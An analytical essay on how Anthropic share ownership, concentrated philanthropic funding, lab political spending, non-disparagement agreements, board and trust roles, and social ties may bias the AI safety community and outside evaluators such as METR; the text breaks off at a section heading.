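A hypothetical foundation has $10 billion, half of it in Anthropic shares, and gives away 5 percent of its assets a year, or $500 million. If the government ordered a pause in frontier development and Anthropic's share price halved, the foundation's assets would fall to $7.5 billion and its annual grants would fall by a quarter, to $375 million. In general, the percentage drop in grants is the fraction of assets in the lab's stock multiplied by the percentage fall in the share price.

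Nobody knows whether a pause would halve the price of Anthropic's shares. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company that owed that much would be in serious trouble if it couldn't train better models. But a pause that bound every lab would also stop rivals from overtaking Anthropic, which could keep selling its existing models. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A pause by Anthropic alone would probably hurt its shareholders more than a pause by every lab, so they have a selfish reason to prefer the latter, though many people without shares prefer it too.

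The fixed payout is also a simplification. Good Ventures' assets fell from $4.4 billion to $4.0 billion in the year to June 2022, according to ProPublica, but its charitable spending rose from $168 million to $344 million. Over the next two years, its assets nearly doubled while its spending rose by only about a tenth. A foundation can keep its grants steady through a bad year, and Moskovitz and Tuna have repeatedly added money to Good Ventures, including $1.9 billion in the year to June 2023. A pause might therefore not cut grants at once, but a lasting fall in the share price would still eventually leave less to give away.

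One reply is that someone who gives money away to prevent a catastrophe should be happy to lose a quarter of it if the catastrophe becomes less likely. Moskovitz's behaviour offers some support for this. On the day of the listing, when the nonprofit holding his former shares had billions at stake, the Times published a statement in which he said that Anthropic and every other frontier lab "should slow down and stop racing." Making a statement costs less than funding a campaign for a pause, but it suggests that the shares had not silenced him.

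The reply works less well for a foundation with several causes. The imaginary foundation lost $125 million a year. At around $5,000 per life saved, which is in the range GiveWell has estimated for its top charities, that money could save 25,000 lives a year if it all went to those charities. A donor who hesitated over a pause for that reason would be weighing certain deaths against an uncertain risk, not acting out of greed, and might in good faith get the answer wrong because the deaths are so much easier to picture.

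Whatever the donor's motives, the foundation's staff and grantees have salaries and projects that depend on the same shares, and they write the reports. One Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 seems to have understood this problem early. He wrote down some personal commitments, including that he would not count his pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay at the company or keep quiet. That commitment is admirable, but only he can tell whether he is keeping it.

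### Mission hedging

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares as a hedge. This strategy, called mission hedging, means owning assets that rise in value when the donor's cause most needs money. Tallinn made a version of this argument when he wrote that his philanthropy is needed more if AI progresses faster.

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a safety donor thinks a dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast. An index fund would leave the donor with $1.2 billion either way. AI shares would leave $1.6 billion if progress is fast and $400 million if it is slow, an average of $1 billion. The index fund would leave more money on average, but by the donor's estimate the AI shares would do more good. Their average value would equal that of $2.6 billion spent when progress is slow, compared with $2.4 billion for the index fund.

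This partly answers the worry about the pause. If a pause makes the world safer, a hedged foundation loses money when it needs money less. However, many people want a pause so that safety researchers have time to catch up. In that case, the foundation would be cutting its research grants just when the research was most likely to succeed.

Shares in a single lab are also a poor hedge against AI risk in general. If OpenAI built something dangerous and left Anthropic far behind, the risk would be high and Anthropic's shares might be worth very little. A donor who only wanted a hedge would spread the money across several labs and the companies that make their chips. The hedging argument also applies only to money meant for AI safety, since a malaria charity doesn't need more money when AI progresses quickly.

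The hedge explains why a clear-headed donor might accept the conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A donor who accepts it has to welcome news that is bad for their investment.

### Selling, or never buying

A foundation that sells its shares keeps its gains so far, pays little or no tax on the sale, and gives up only future growth. But if Bass's figures are right, selling the stake in early 2025 would have left $500 million for charity instead of $7.7 billion. People who say the holders should have sold then imply that greater independence among funders would have been worth $7.2 billion in lost grants. That might be true, but they should give reasons for it.

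A partial sale gives up less and still reduces the risk. If the imaginary foundation sold until Anthropic made up a tenth of its assets, the same halving of the share price would cut its grants by 5 percent instead of 25. Effective altruists have especially good reason to want this protection, because many of them lived through the collapse of FTX. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told Pollard that they have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A charity with several funders isn't much safer if they all own the same stock.

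Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He later explained that he mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans or taking part in something he thought increased AI risk. Another important consideration was that he expected to be susceptible to bias in Anthropic's favour, both in what he thought and in what he said.

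Tallinn discussed the same concern about approval with two critics of the labs around the time he invested. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He may be right about himself, because his shares help pay for other people's safety work. Dai was not running a foundation and mostly had his judgement to offer, so it made sense for him to protect it.

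## Dependence on a few grantmakers

Most safety groups own no shares in a lab, but they depend on grants. Most of the grant money comes from a few funders, some of whom hold or have held shares in labs. These funders decide which groups can afford to hire, so they can change what the whole field works on without asking anyone to keep quiet.

### How concentrated the money is

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. He added that groups Open Philanthropy supported often got about 80 percent of their funding from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation." His estimate excludes government and company funding.

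The sums have grown a great deal since then. The funder's technical safety team made about $40 million of grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, after tripling its staff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts a wider portfolio, which also covers security and the training of new people, at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

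Other funders have grown too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives these rough estimates for the five largest:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
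| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to about 56 percent in 2026. These percentages are approximate because some of the money appears in two rows and the Longview figure assumes that the second half of the year matches the first. The fall is only partly reassuring, since about 14 percent of the expected 2026 total comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. A group that replaced a Coefficient grant with one from the OpenAI Foundation would have a different funder, but probably not one with less at stake in the labs.

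A former Coefficient grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. This makes grants faster, but it also means that one or two people can decide, based on their taste, whether an organization exists.

### Selection without censorship

A graduate might want to reduce the risk from AI by campaigning for a legal cap on the size of training runs. If they have seen the largest funder renew grants for testing whether models hide their reasoning but reject campaigns, they may never apply, or may apply to do testing instead. Even a complete list of the funder's rejections would not show that this had happened.

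Applicants who aren't told why they were rejected have to guess. In late 2024 the head of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team complained online that most guesses about why it had declined to fund something were wrong. That is probably true, but people can still act on them. Another participant in the discussion suspected that publicly criticizing Moskovitz could hurt a group's chances of a Good Ventures grant. The participant gave no example, but a cautious director might still avoid such criticism.

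The groups that funders like grow fast. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. It had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. These may all be excellent grants, but a group that never gets the money to hire will have no former staff among the next generation of grantmakers.

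Coefficient is also designing more of the field. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post its staff published in 2026, says they closed an open call for proposals to free up time for finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. People with ideas that the staff haven't had, or don't like, now have one less way to seek funding. However, one of the gaps the staff wanted to fill was the lack of a credible scorecard of AI companies, which a funder devoted to protecting the labs would be unlikely to want.

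A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* worried that the donations expected from Anthropic's staff could also sway advisers who serve several donors. Suppose an adviser directs an Anthropic employee's money to technical research and another client's money to a campaign for a pause. The employee may feel that their gift indirectly paid for the campaign, because the other client would otherwise have had to support the research. To avoid upsetting the employee, the adviser might stop recommending the campaign to anyone. The commenter reported no case of this happening.

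### What the largest funder avoids

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. It told the affected groups that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. By Todd's account, the work it had recently stopped funding included:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- research on digital sentience and on regulating explosive economic growth
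- groups from the rationality community, a movement devoted to better reasoning, including MIRI and the forum LessWrong
- outreach to high school students

Good Ventures also could not support political campaigns, because US law forbids foundations from doing so. It gave little or nothing to many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear to be acting for an American funder.

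Five percent of a huge foundation's giving is a lot of money to the people who lose it. Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund round he worked on, he estimated that these groups had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did. This is a selection effect, though its estimated size is one person's impression.

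The list does not appear to have been drawn up to protect Anthropic. High school outreach and digital sentience pose no obvious threat to the company. MIRI wants to stop frontier development, but it lost its funding along with rationalist groups that had no such campaign. Concern for the donors' reputation explains the pattern better. Moskovitz has not cut off everyone involved. He has since helped pay for Lightcone Commons, a new fund announced by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and has been one of the sharpest critics of these withdrawals.

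A funder's concern for its reputation can also bias its staff. A critic of the withdrawals argued that Open Philanthropy's staff had to stay in agreement with Good Ventures, so they would estimate a project's value less accurately wherever Good Ventures had strong feelings about its image. The staff rejected much of that account and said they regularly found other donors for conservative groups. They have also been fairly open about the general problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of the money, and it asks other donors to correct for the blind spots the two of them have. It says it can typically offer those donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. If that's right, some of the best work available is being neglected.

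### Why PauseAI US gets no money from Coefficient

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organizes protests and lobbies for a global halt to frontier development. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, written in late 2025, she says that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that the true reason was that "they serve Anthropic's interests." She accuses its staff of lying to her. Transformer repeated the charge in March 2026 in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which disclosed that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder.

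The conflict of interest was real, since Moskovitz still owned Anthropic shares in 2023. But Elmore cites no document or conversation showing that the shares influenced the decision, and she doesn't say what reasons the staff gave her. She had put the charge differently a year earlier, writing in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons," which could mean only that it feared controversy.

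Lobbying law, one alternative explanation, may account for a smaller or more carefully worded grant, but not for the absence of any grant. US charities may spend only a limited part of their budget on lobbying, and a private foundation such as Good Ventures pays a tax on any grant it earmarks for lobbying. Under the formula most lobbying charities use, a charity with PauseAI US's budget of $440,000 could spend up to $88,000 a year on lobbying, including no more than $22,000 on urging the public to contact legislators. But protests at a company's office and general education about AI risk mostly fall outside these limits, and a foundation may give a charity unrestricted money even if the charity does some lobbying. Manifund's *PauseAI US* records a $90,000 donation to the group through Manifund, a grantmaking platform that is itself a charity.

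Reputation is a better explanation. A foundation that dropped LessWrong to spare itself trouble probably wouldn't want its name on street protests. Elmore is also combative. Her post calls effective altruists tedious and working at AI labs evil, and several sympathetic readers told her she was driving away people who agreed with her. One reader replied that her bluntness was a relief and attracted others who had grown tired of the movement. Few foundations like to fund someone who has accused their staff of lying, but the accusation can't explain a refusal that came before it.

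Staff may also have doubted that the protests would work. Elmore argued in the replies to her post that effective altruists underestimate movements like hers because they expect either a full pause or nothing. She said that shifting public opinion also helps many lesser safety measures. A reader then asked her for numbers on what the group had achieved and at what cost. Her argument is plausible, but such effects are hard to measure, and grantmakers who prefer measurable results would give them less weight. She also pointed out that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout to dismiss the idea. Funding can create a similar problem, since a group turned down for being small may lack the money to grow.

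Small size is a more mundane obstacle to funding. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. At that pace, a grant covering PauseAI US's entire annual budget would warrant about four days of a grantmaker's time. But Elmore describes being refused, so she was not simply overlooked.

PauseAI US's own funding is the strongest evidence against the charge. Elmore has named the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his published priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. So a large stake in Anthropic doesn't by itself stop a donor from funding a campaign against the company's business, though Tallinn may be unusual.

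### Does Coefficient fund critics of the labs?

The Open Philanthropy policy head who complained about wrong guesses also wrote that frontier companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people should criticize their reckless behaviour. The same post said that several grantees regularly did so, as did many of their senior employees, but that it happened "too infrequently." Organizations that Open Philanthropy had directed money to were also advocating policies that nearly all the labs opposed. When readers doubted this, the policy head shared a list of examples that a colleague had collected, then corrected it because it included journalists from a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining entries show that some grantees do criticize the labs, but a list that a funder's own staff gather to answer an accusation is poor evidence of how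 often they do.

The Center for AI Safety may have had no grant to lose when it attacked Anthropic in 2026, which makes it a weaker example of a funded critic. Todd reported in January 2025 that it was no longer receiving money from Open Philanthropy.

Criticizing a lab's security is also very different from campaigning to stop its main business. The policy head explained that most of the AI money had gone to training people and to basic research because the staff were too uncertain about the risks to back many specific interventions. That uncertainty would be a reason not to fund a campaign for any single policy, even one that Anthropic strongly supported. The reason is respectable, but it becomes harder to defend as the funder comes to expect transformative AI sooner. Coefficient now writes that it may arrive within a few years, which would leave less time to stay neutral about what to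 do.

The available evidence doesn't show that Coefficient refuses to fund PauseAI US in order to serve Anthropic, and that probably isn't what its staff had in mind. Elmore makes a subtler argument in her replies that is harder to dismiss. She thinks the community rejects a pause mainly because supporting one would mean losing access to the labs and their respect. Staff who shared the community's opposition to a pause could turn her down sincerely, and Anthropic would benefit just as much. A good test would be whether Coefficient would fund a pause campaign with a polite director, respectable backers and a careful plan for measuring results. If it turned that campaign down too, concerns about reputation and effectiveness would no longer explain much.

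### Lab money in politics

Anthropic also funds advocacy directly. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a new group that campaigns for AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026), and it gave another $20 million in July. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that the group has ties to two super PACs, one for each major party, which can spend unlimited money on elections. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had therefore given up to a quarter of the group's funding by then, and up to 40 percent after its second gift.

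Anthropic says that Public First Action may use its gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. This restriction matters less than it sounds, because if Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on education, Anthropic's gift would let it move that money to elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from campaign records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC network. Anthropic's employees can also each contribute up to $5,000 a year to candidates through AnthroPAC, a committee described in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

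On the other side, OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours lighter regulation. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores of New York. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats both companies as parts of one industry effort, worth more than $180 million, that drowns out ordinary voters. This is a fair complaint about money in politics, but it obscures a policy disagreement, since one network wants rules that the other was set up to resist.

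Anthropic argued in February that the policies it was backing were not self-serving because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like it. This is partly convincing, since a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny could have joined Leading the Future or stayed out. But the original priorities of the group Anthropic was backing were transparency, federal safeguards, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled bioweapons and cyberattacks. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and none of these policies would stop it from training its next model. In July the company went further and said governments should eventually be able to slow or block the deployment of dangerous models, whereas PauseAI US wants to halt their development.

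Anthropic's two gifts add up to about ninety times PauseAI US's annual budget. Legislators will hear far more often from safety advocates funded by a lab than from other safety advocates, and may reasonably assume that the lab-funded side's requests are the most that any safety advocates want. But without Anthropic's money, Leading the Future would have faced a much weaker opponent, which would probably have led to less regulation rather than a pause.

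### Predictions for 2031

In the spring of 2026, an essay posted on an effective altruist forum described the whole arrangement as a Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a trap that people build together though none of them wants it. The essay argues that effective altruism sent people into AI companies, the companies made them rich, and their donations now return to the groups that are supposed to oversee the companies. Nobody has to act in bad faith. Unusually for this debate, the essay made predictions. If it is right, then within five years:

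1. Money from Anthropic shares will dominate the funding of AI safety nonprofits, with a share above 40 percent.
2. Groups that have recommended binding limits on frontier development will grow more slowly than the field's funding as a whole.
3. METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

The essay would count as wrong if, by then, more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the findings of safety groups had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

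The first prediction could come true early, depending on how one counts. If Good Ventures holds the stake that critics attribute to it, Anthropic shares make up about half of its assets. Good Ventures expected to supply around $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, more than half of the field's total. About 27 percent of the field's funding might therefore depend on Anthropic stock before most of the company's employees can sell a share. That estimate is only as reliable as the claim about the stake, and a foundation can pay for its grants by selling other assets.

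The second prediction is too easy to confirm. Elmore hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. If PauseAI US's budget grew to that size, it would have more than doubled in a year. That would be a major success for a three-person group, but still slower growth than that of AI safety funding overall, which roughly tripled. Technical groups can also spend large sums on computing power, which protest groups don't need. To show bias, someone would have to compare groups of similar quality that could have used similar amounts of money.

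METR's growth would also be a confusing test. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it told Transformer that in practice it has generally been much stricter than that. If Anthropic's staff become the field's main donors, METR will therefore probably grow more slowly than evaluators that accept their money freely, whether or not the donors are biased. The conditions for proving the essay wrong are hard to meet, because binding constraints depend on legislators and courts far more than on who funds safety research. If Anthropic money made up 30 percent of the field's funding in 2031 and other industry money 25 percent, the first prediction would have failed, but the essay still would not count as wrong.

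## Staff moves, family ties and shared workplaces

Many people in the safety community and at the labs know each other and live around San Francisco Bay. Their personal and professional ties don't appear in any list of grants, and can affect people whose employers take no money from a lab. METR, for example, can turn down donations from Anthropic's staff, but it can't easily stop its own staff from marrying Anthropic employees or applying for jobs at the company.

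### Working for a lab, or hoping to

A nonprofit researcher who is drafting a harsh paper about a lab may want to work there in two years. Even without any threat from the lab, the researcher may be tempted to soften the paper because a hiring manager could read it. The salaries add to the temptation. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

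The community's institutions encourage these moves. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, has long listed lab jobs on its job board alongside jobs at nonprofits. In 2024 a member of the LessWrong team urged it to stop listing OpenAI jobs, but it kept listing those in safety and security. Listing them makes sense if the people who take them reduce the risk. However, a charity would have to admit its own mistake if it sent people to a lab and later decided that the lab was harmful. The charity also has some leverage, since labs presumably want the applicants it sends.

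Carlsmith moved to Anthropic partly because he wanted to help write the constitution for Claude, its AI model, which sets out how the model should behave and what it should value. He also wanted to see at first hand what he had been writing about from a distance. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He believed a frontier lab could do some useful things better than outsiders could, such as studying alarming behaviour in the strongest models and publishing the results. But he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing such things even when they would cripple its business.

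Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could say in public. The company must approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally tells the communications staff what he plans to write on AI. He said that losing the freedom to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave. These are good terms, but he was already a well-known writer when he asked for them, and a new graduate might not think to ask.

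He took seriously the worry that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the safety community's talent, which could make people think alike and be less willing to speak out against the company. He joined anyway because he thought this particular job suited him better at Anthropic than elsewhere.

One reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. He agreed that the conflict was real but didn't want to turn down so much money casually, partly because he could donate it and partly because it would give him security and help him support a family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later. His answer confirms that people doing safety work inside the company can lose money by recommending caution.

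### Contracts that forbade criticism

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after an outcry.

Anthropic had used similar clauses, but only in some severance agreements. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote that he knew of them, and in July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that they conflicted with the company's mission. He said the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce those already signed. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point."

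Habryka called this a lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly done so. Carlsmith wrote that the secret agreements were bad and that McCandlish's comment seemed misleading, though McCandlish had since clarified it.

A secret ban on criticism does more damage than an open one. Suppose ten people leave a lab and three of them have secretly promised not to criticize it. If all ten stay quiet, outsiders can't tell the three who are bound from the seven who may be content, so nobody's silence is strong evidence of their views. Silence from former Anthropic staff has been stronger evidence since July 2024, but many of them presumably still own shares, which most holders can't freely sell until 2027.

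### Holden Karnofsky's marriage

Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, when he joined OpenAI's board, and they have since married. He has told readers that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, but declined to say how large it was. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported from the listing documents that each founder holds about 240 million Anthropic shares. At the listing price, Amodei's stake was worth about $19.9 billion. If she keeps her non-binding pledge to give away 80 percent, she will still have about $4 billion.

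A forum commenter suggested that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate her whole stake, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important votes. He said he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, whatever she owned. He called his conflict of interest significant and said it "isn't going away." He added that he had publicly said the world would pause if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would tend to lower the value of her shares.

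Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his role in funding decisions, especially given his marriage. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. At Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank, he kept working on a plan for AI companies to watch for early signs of dangerous capabilities and promise in advance to have protections ready, or to pause until they did.

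Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known version of this idea, and in January 2025 Karnofsky joined the company to work on it as a "member of technical staff" under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that the company did not announce his hiring. Karnofsky had once written that he might decide he couldn't work on AI safety standards because of his conflict of interest. Instead, he promoted much the same approach at the community's largest funder, at a think tank and finally at his wife's company. This continuity suggests that the new job did not change his mind, but he was close to Anthropic's founders before the company existed, so his earlier views are not an independent baseline.

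Karnofsky's marriage may have affected other people's speech more than his own. Before 2024, an Open Philanthropy employee who publicly attacked Anthropic would have been attacking a company co-founded by the wife of one of Open Philanthropy's founders. Karnofsky has complained that people wrongly infer from his marriage that he agrees with Anthropic on particular issues. But a junior employee or grantee could make the same mistake and keep quiet, even if Karnofsky would have welcomed the criticism. He often opens meetings by disclosing the conflict, which helps people judge what he says but doesn't make up for criticism that others withheld.

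### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Members of the safety community have also helped govern Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board until 2024. According to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, Muehlhauser stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He explained that the board seat conflicted with the policy advocacy Open Philanthropy supported. Some observers thought he had given up the more important role.

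Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic says the trust's members own no shares and are paid only for their time. The company's board chose the first five members, introduced in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and existing members now choose new ones in consultation with the company. Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* gives the dates of the early departures from the trust.

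| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly GiveWell | 2023 to present, chair |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a charity GiveWell has long supported | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, later the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 to December 2023 |
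| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | 2025 to present |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 to present |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 to present |

Robinson had the clearest tie to effective altruism. By the time he left the Trust, he was running the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organizations. In his parting statement, published by Anthropic (2026), he said he continued to admire the leadership's commitment to safety. He may well have meant it, and after more than two years on the Trust he knew more about the company than most of its critics did. But a member of the movement who was thinking of attacking Anthropic would have known that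 the head of the Centre thought well of the company's leadership.

Some trustees took their conflicts of interest seriously. Matheny left to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at a US government institute. The community lost some of its influence by keeping this independence. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the Trust, noted in 2026 that its members seemed strong on foreign policy and economics but weaker on the danger of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz read the October listing documents and thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of those documents, still lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise.

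Trustees cannot own shares in Anthropic, but Cuéllar's career shows that they can still have the prospect of a well-paid job there. He ran Carnegie when Karnofsky worked there, joined the Trust in January 2026, and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). In April, while he was a trustee, the Trust appointed a new director, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority of its board. No public evidence suggests that he wanted a job at the company then.

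### Friends, offices and parties

Social life may shape people's views more than money does. An Anthropic employee replying to Carlsmith's post argued that his shares barely affected his decisions, because so many colleagues planned to donate to similar causes that his own stake hardly mattered. He thought choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect on how people approached these questions. He said his likely biases included his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, his wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know.

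Another commenter replied that not consciously thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him. His list is more persuasive than his comparison, because people more readily admit that friends influence them than that money does.

The Bay Area offers many chances for this kind of influence. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, has hosted people from safety groups and labs. Karnofsky, Christiano and Dario Amodei once lived together. In such places, someone who thinks a lab should shut down has to say so to people they like. The view that the lab is doing fine can go unchallenged for weeks.

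A longtime member of the safety community recalled mentioning, at a happy hour with several Anthropic employees, that Dustin Moskovitz had believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The group agreed that this was "kinda weird," and the conversation moved on. About a year later, he wrote publicly that the matter was extremely important and that he regretted letting it drop. The employees had not asked him to be quiet, but the evening was pleasant and pressing the point would have been awkward. This is one person's memory of one conversation, but first-hand accounts of a friendly setting softening a criticism are rare.

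Pessimists about AI have their own offices and friends, so the same pressure can also push people toward pessimism. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who held a range of views. He refused to promise that his views would never move closer to those of his colleagues, because he might learn something from them.

### The dispute over effective altruism

In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term." Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization." Askell was once married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

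Many effective altruists found this evasive. They pointed out that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign a pledge to give a tenth of their income to effective charities, and that Askell was the 67th. Critics also found Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's wedding website, apparently from 2017, which said they were both excited about effective altruism. Some said the answers made them less confident that Anthropic would be honest about more important matters.

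Others thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website. One person who had tried to hire leaders for effective altruist organizations said several candidates had declined because they didn't want people criticizing their private lives on the movement's forum. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist said he wouldn't have given those answers himself and thought they were misleading in isolation. But he sympathized with anyone who had a journalist searching their old statements for the most damaging ones. He said Anthropic was far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, but much less close than the movement's own organizations. He also noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists.

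People do leave movements, and Daniela Amodei may sincerely not identify with effective altruism. Her claim not to be an expert is harder to believe because her husband co-founded two of the movement's most important institutions. Dario Amodei has been more candid, saying that he isn't an effective altruist but shares some of the movement's ideas, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese article based on a New York Times profile. Reporters and legislators need to know about such links to judge what the two groups say about each other, so playing them down does some harm even if the motive is only to avoid bad publicity.

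### Critics on the inside

People who move to a lab can also change it. Even a detailed and hostile account of Anthropic's lobbying against California's 2024 AI safety bill says that the company softened its opposition after staff pushed back. Outside critics could not have applied the same pressure, because Anthropic depends on its researchers and would struggle to replace them. But the researchers' influence may be shrinking. Anthropic now employs more than 5,000 people, and sources including three former employees told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

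Former staff know where to look for problems, and reporters listen to them. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, are among the most prominent critics of the labs. Some current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also spoken out, signing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Carlsmith told readers he hadn't signed because he was unsure about requiring public support, but that he still might.

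His essay harshly criticized his new employer. He wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own. One reader called the essay a full justification for not taking the job. But he published it about two weeks before he started, so it isn't evidence of how freely people write about Anthropic after several years there.

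## Evaluators who need the labs' permission

Outside evaluators also work inside the labs, but they answer to a different employer, and many take no money from the companies they test. They still need a company's permission, because the strongest models often run internally before anyone else can use them, and the company owns the records of what those models did. The company decides who comes in, what they may look at and when they must leave. It can usually remove confidential details from whatever they publish.

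METR is the best case for studying this dependence because it already refuses payment from AI companies, the most obvious tie. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could pay its staff for some time if every lab shut it out. But it would have much less to report, and donors presumably support it partly because it has access to information they can't get. METR has piloted risk assessments with only five companies, so it could not easily replace one that withdrew access.

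### From reading reports to working inside

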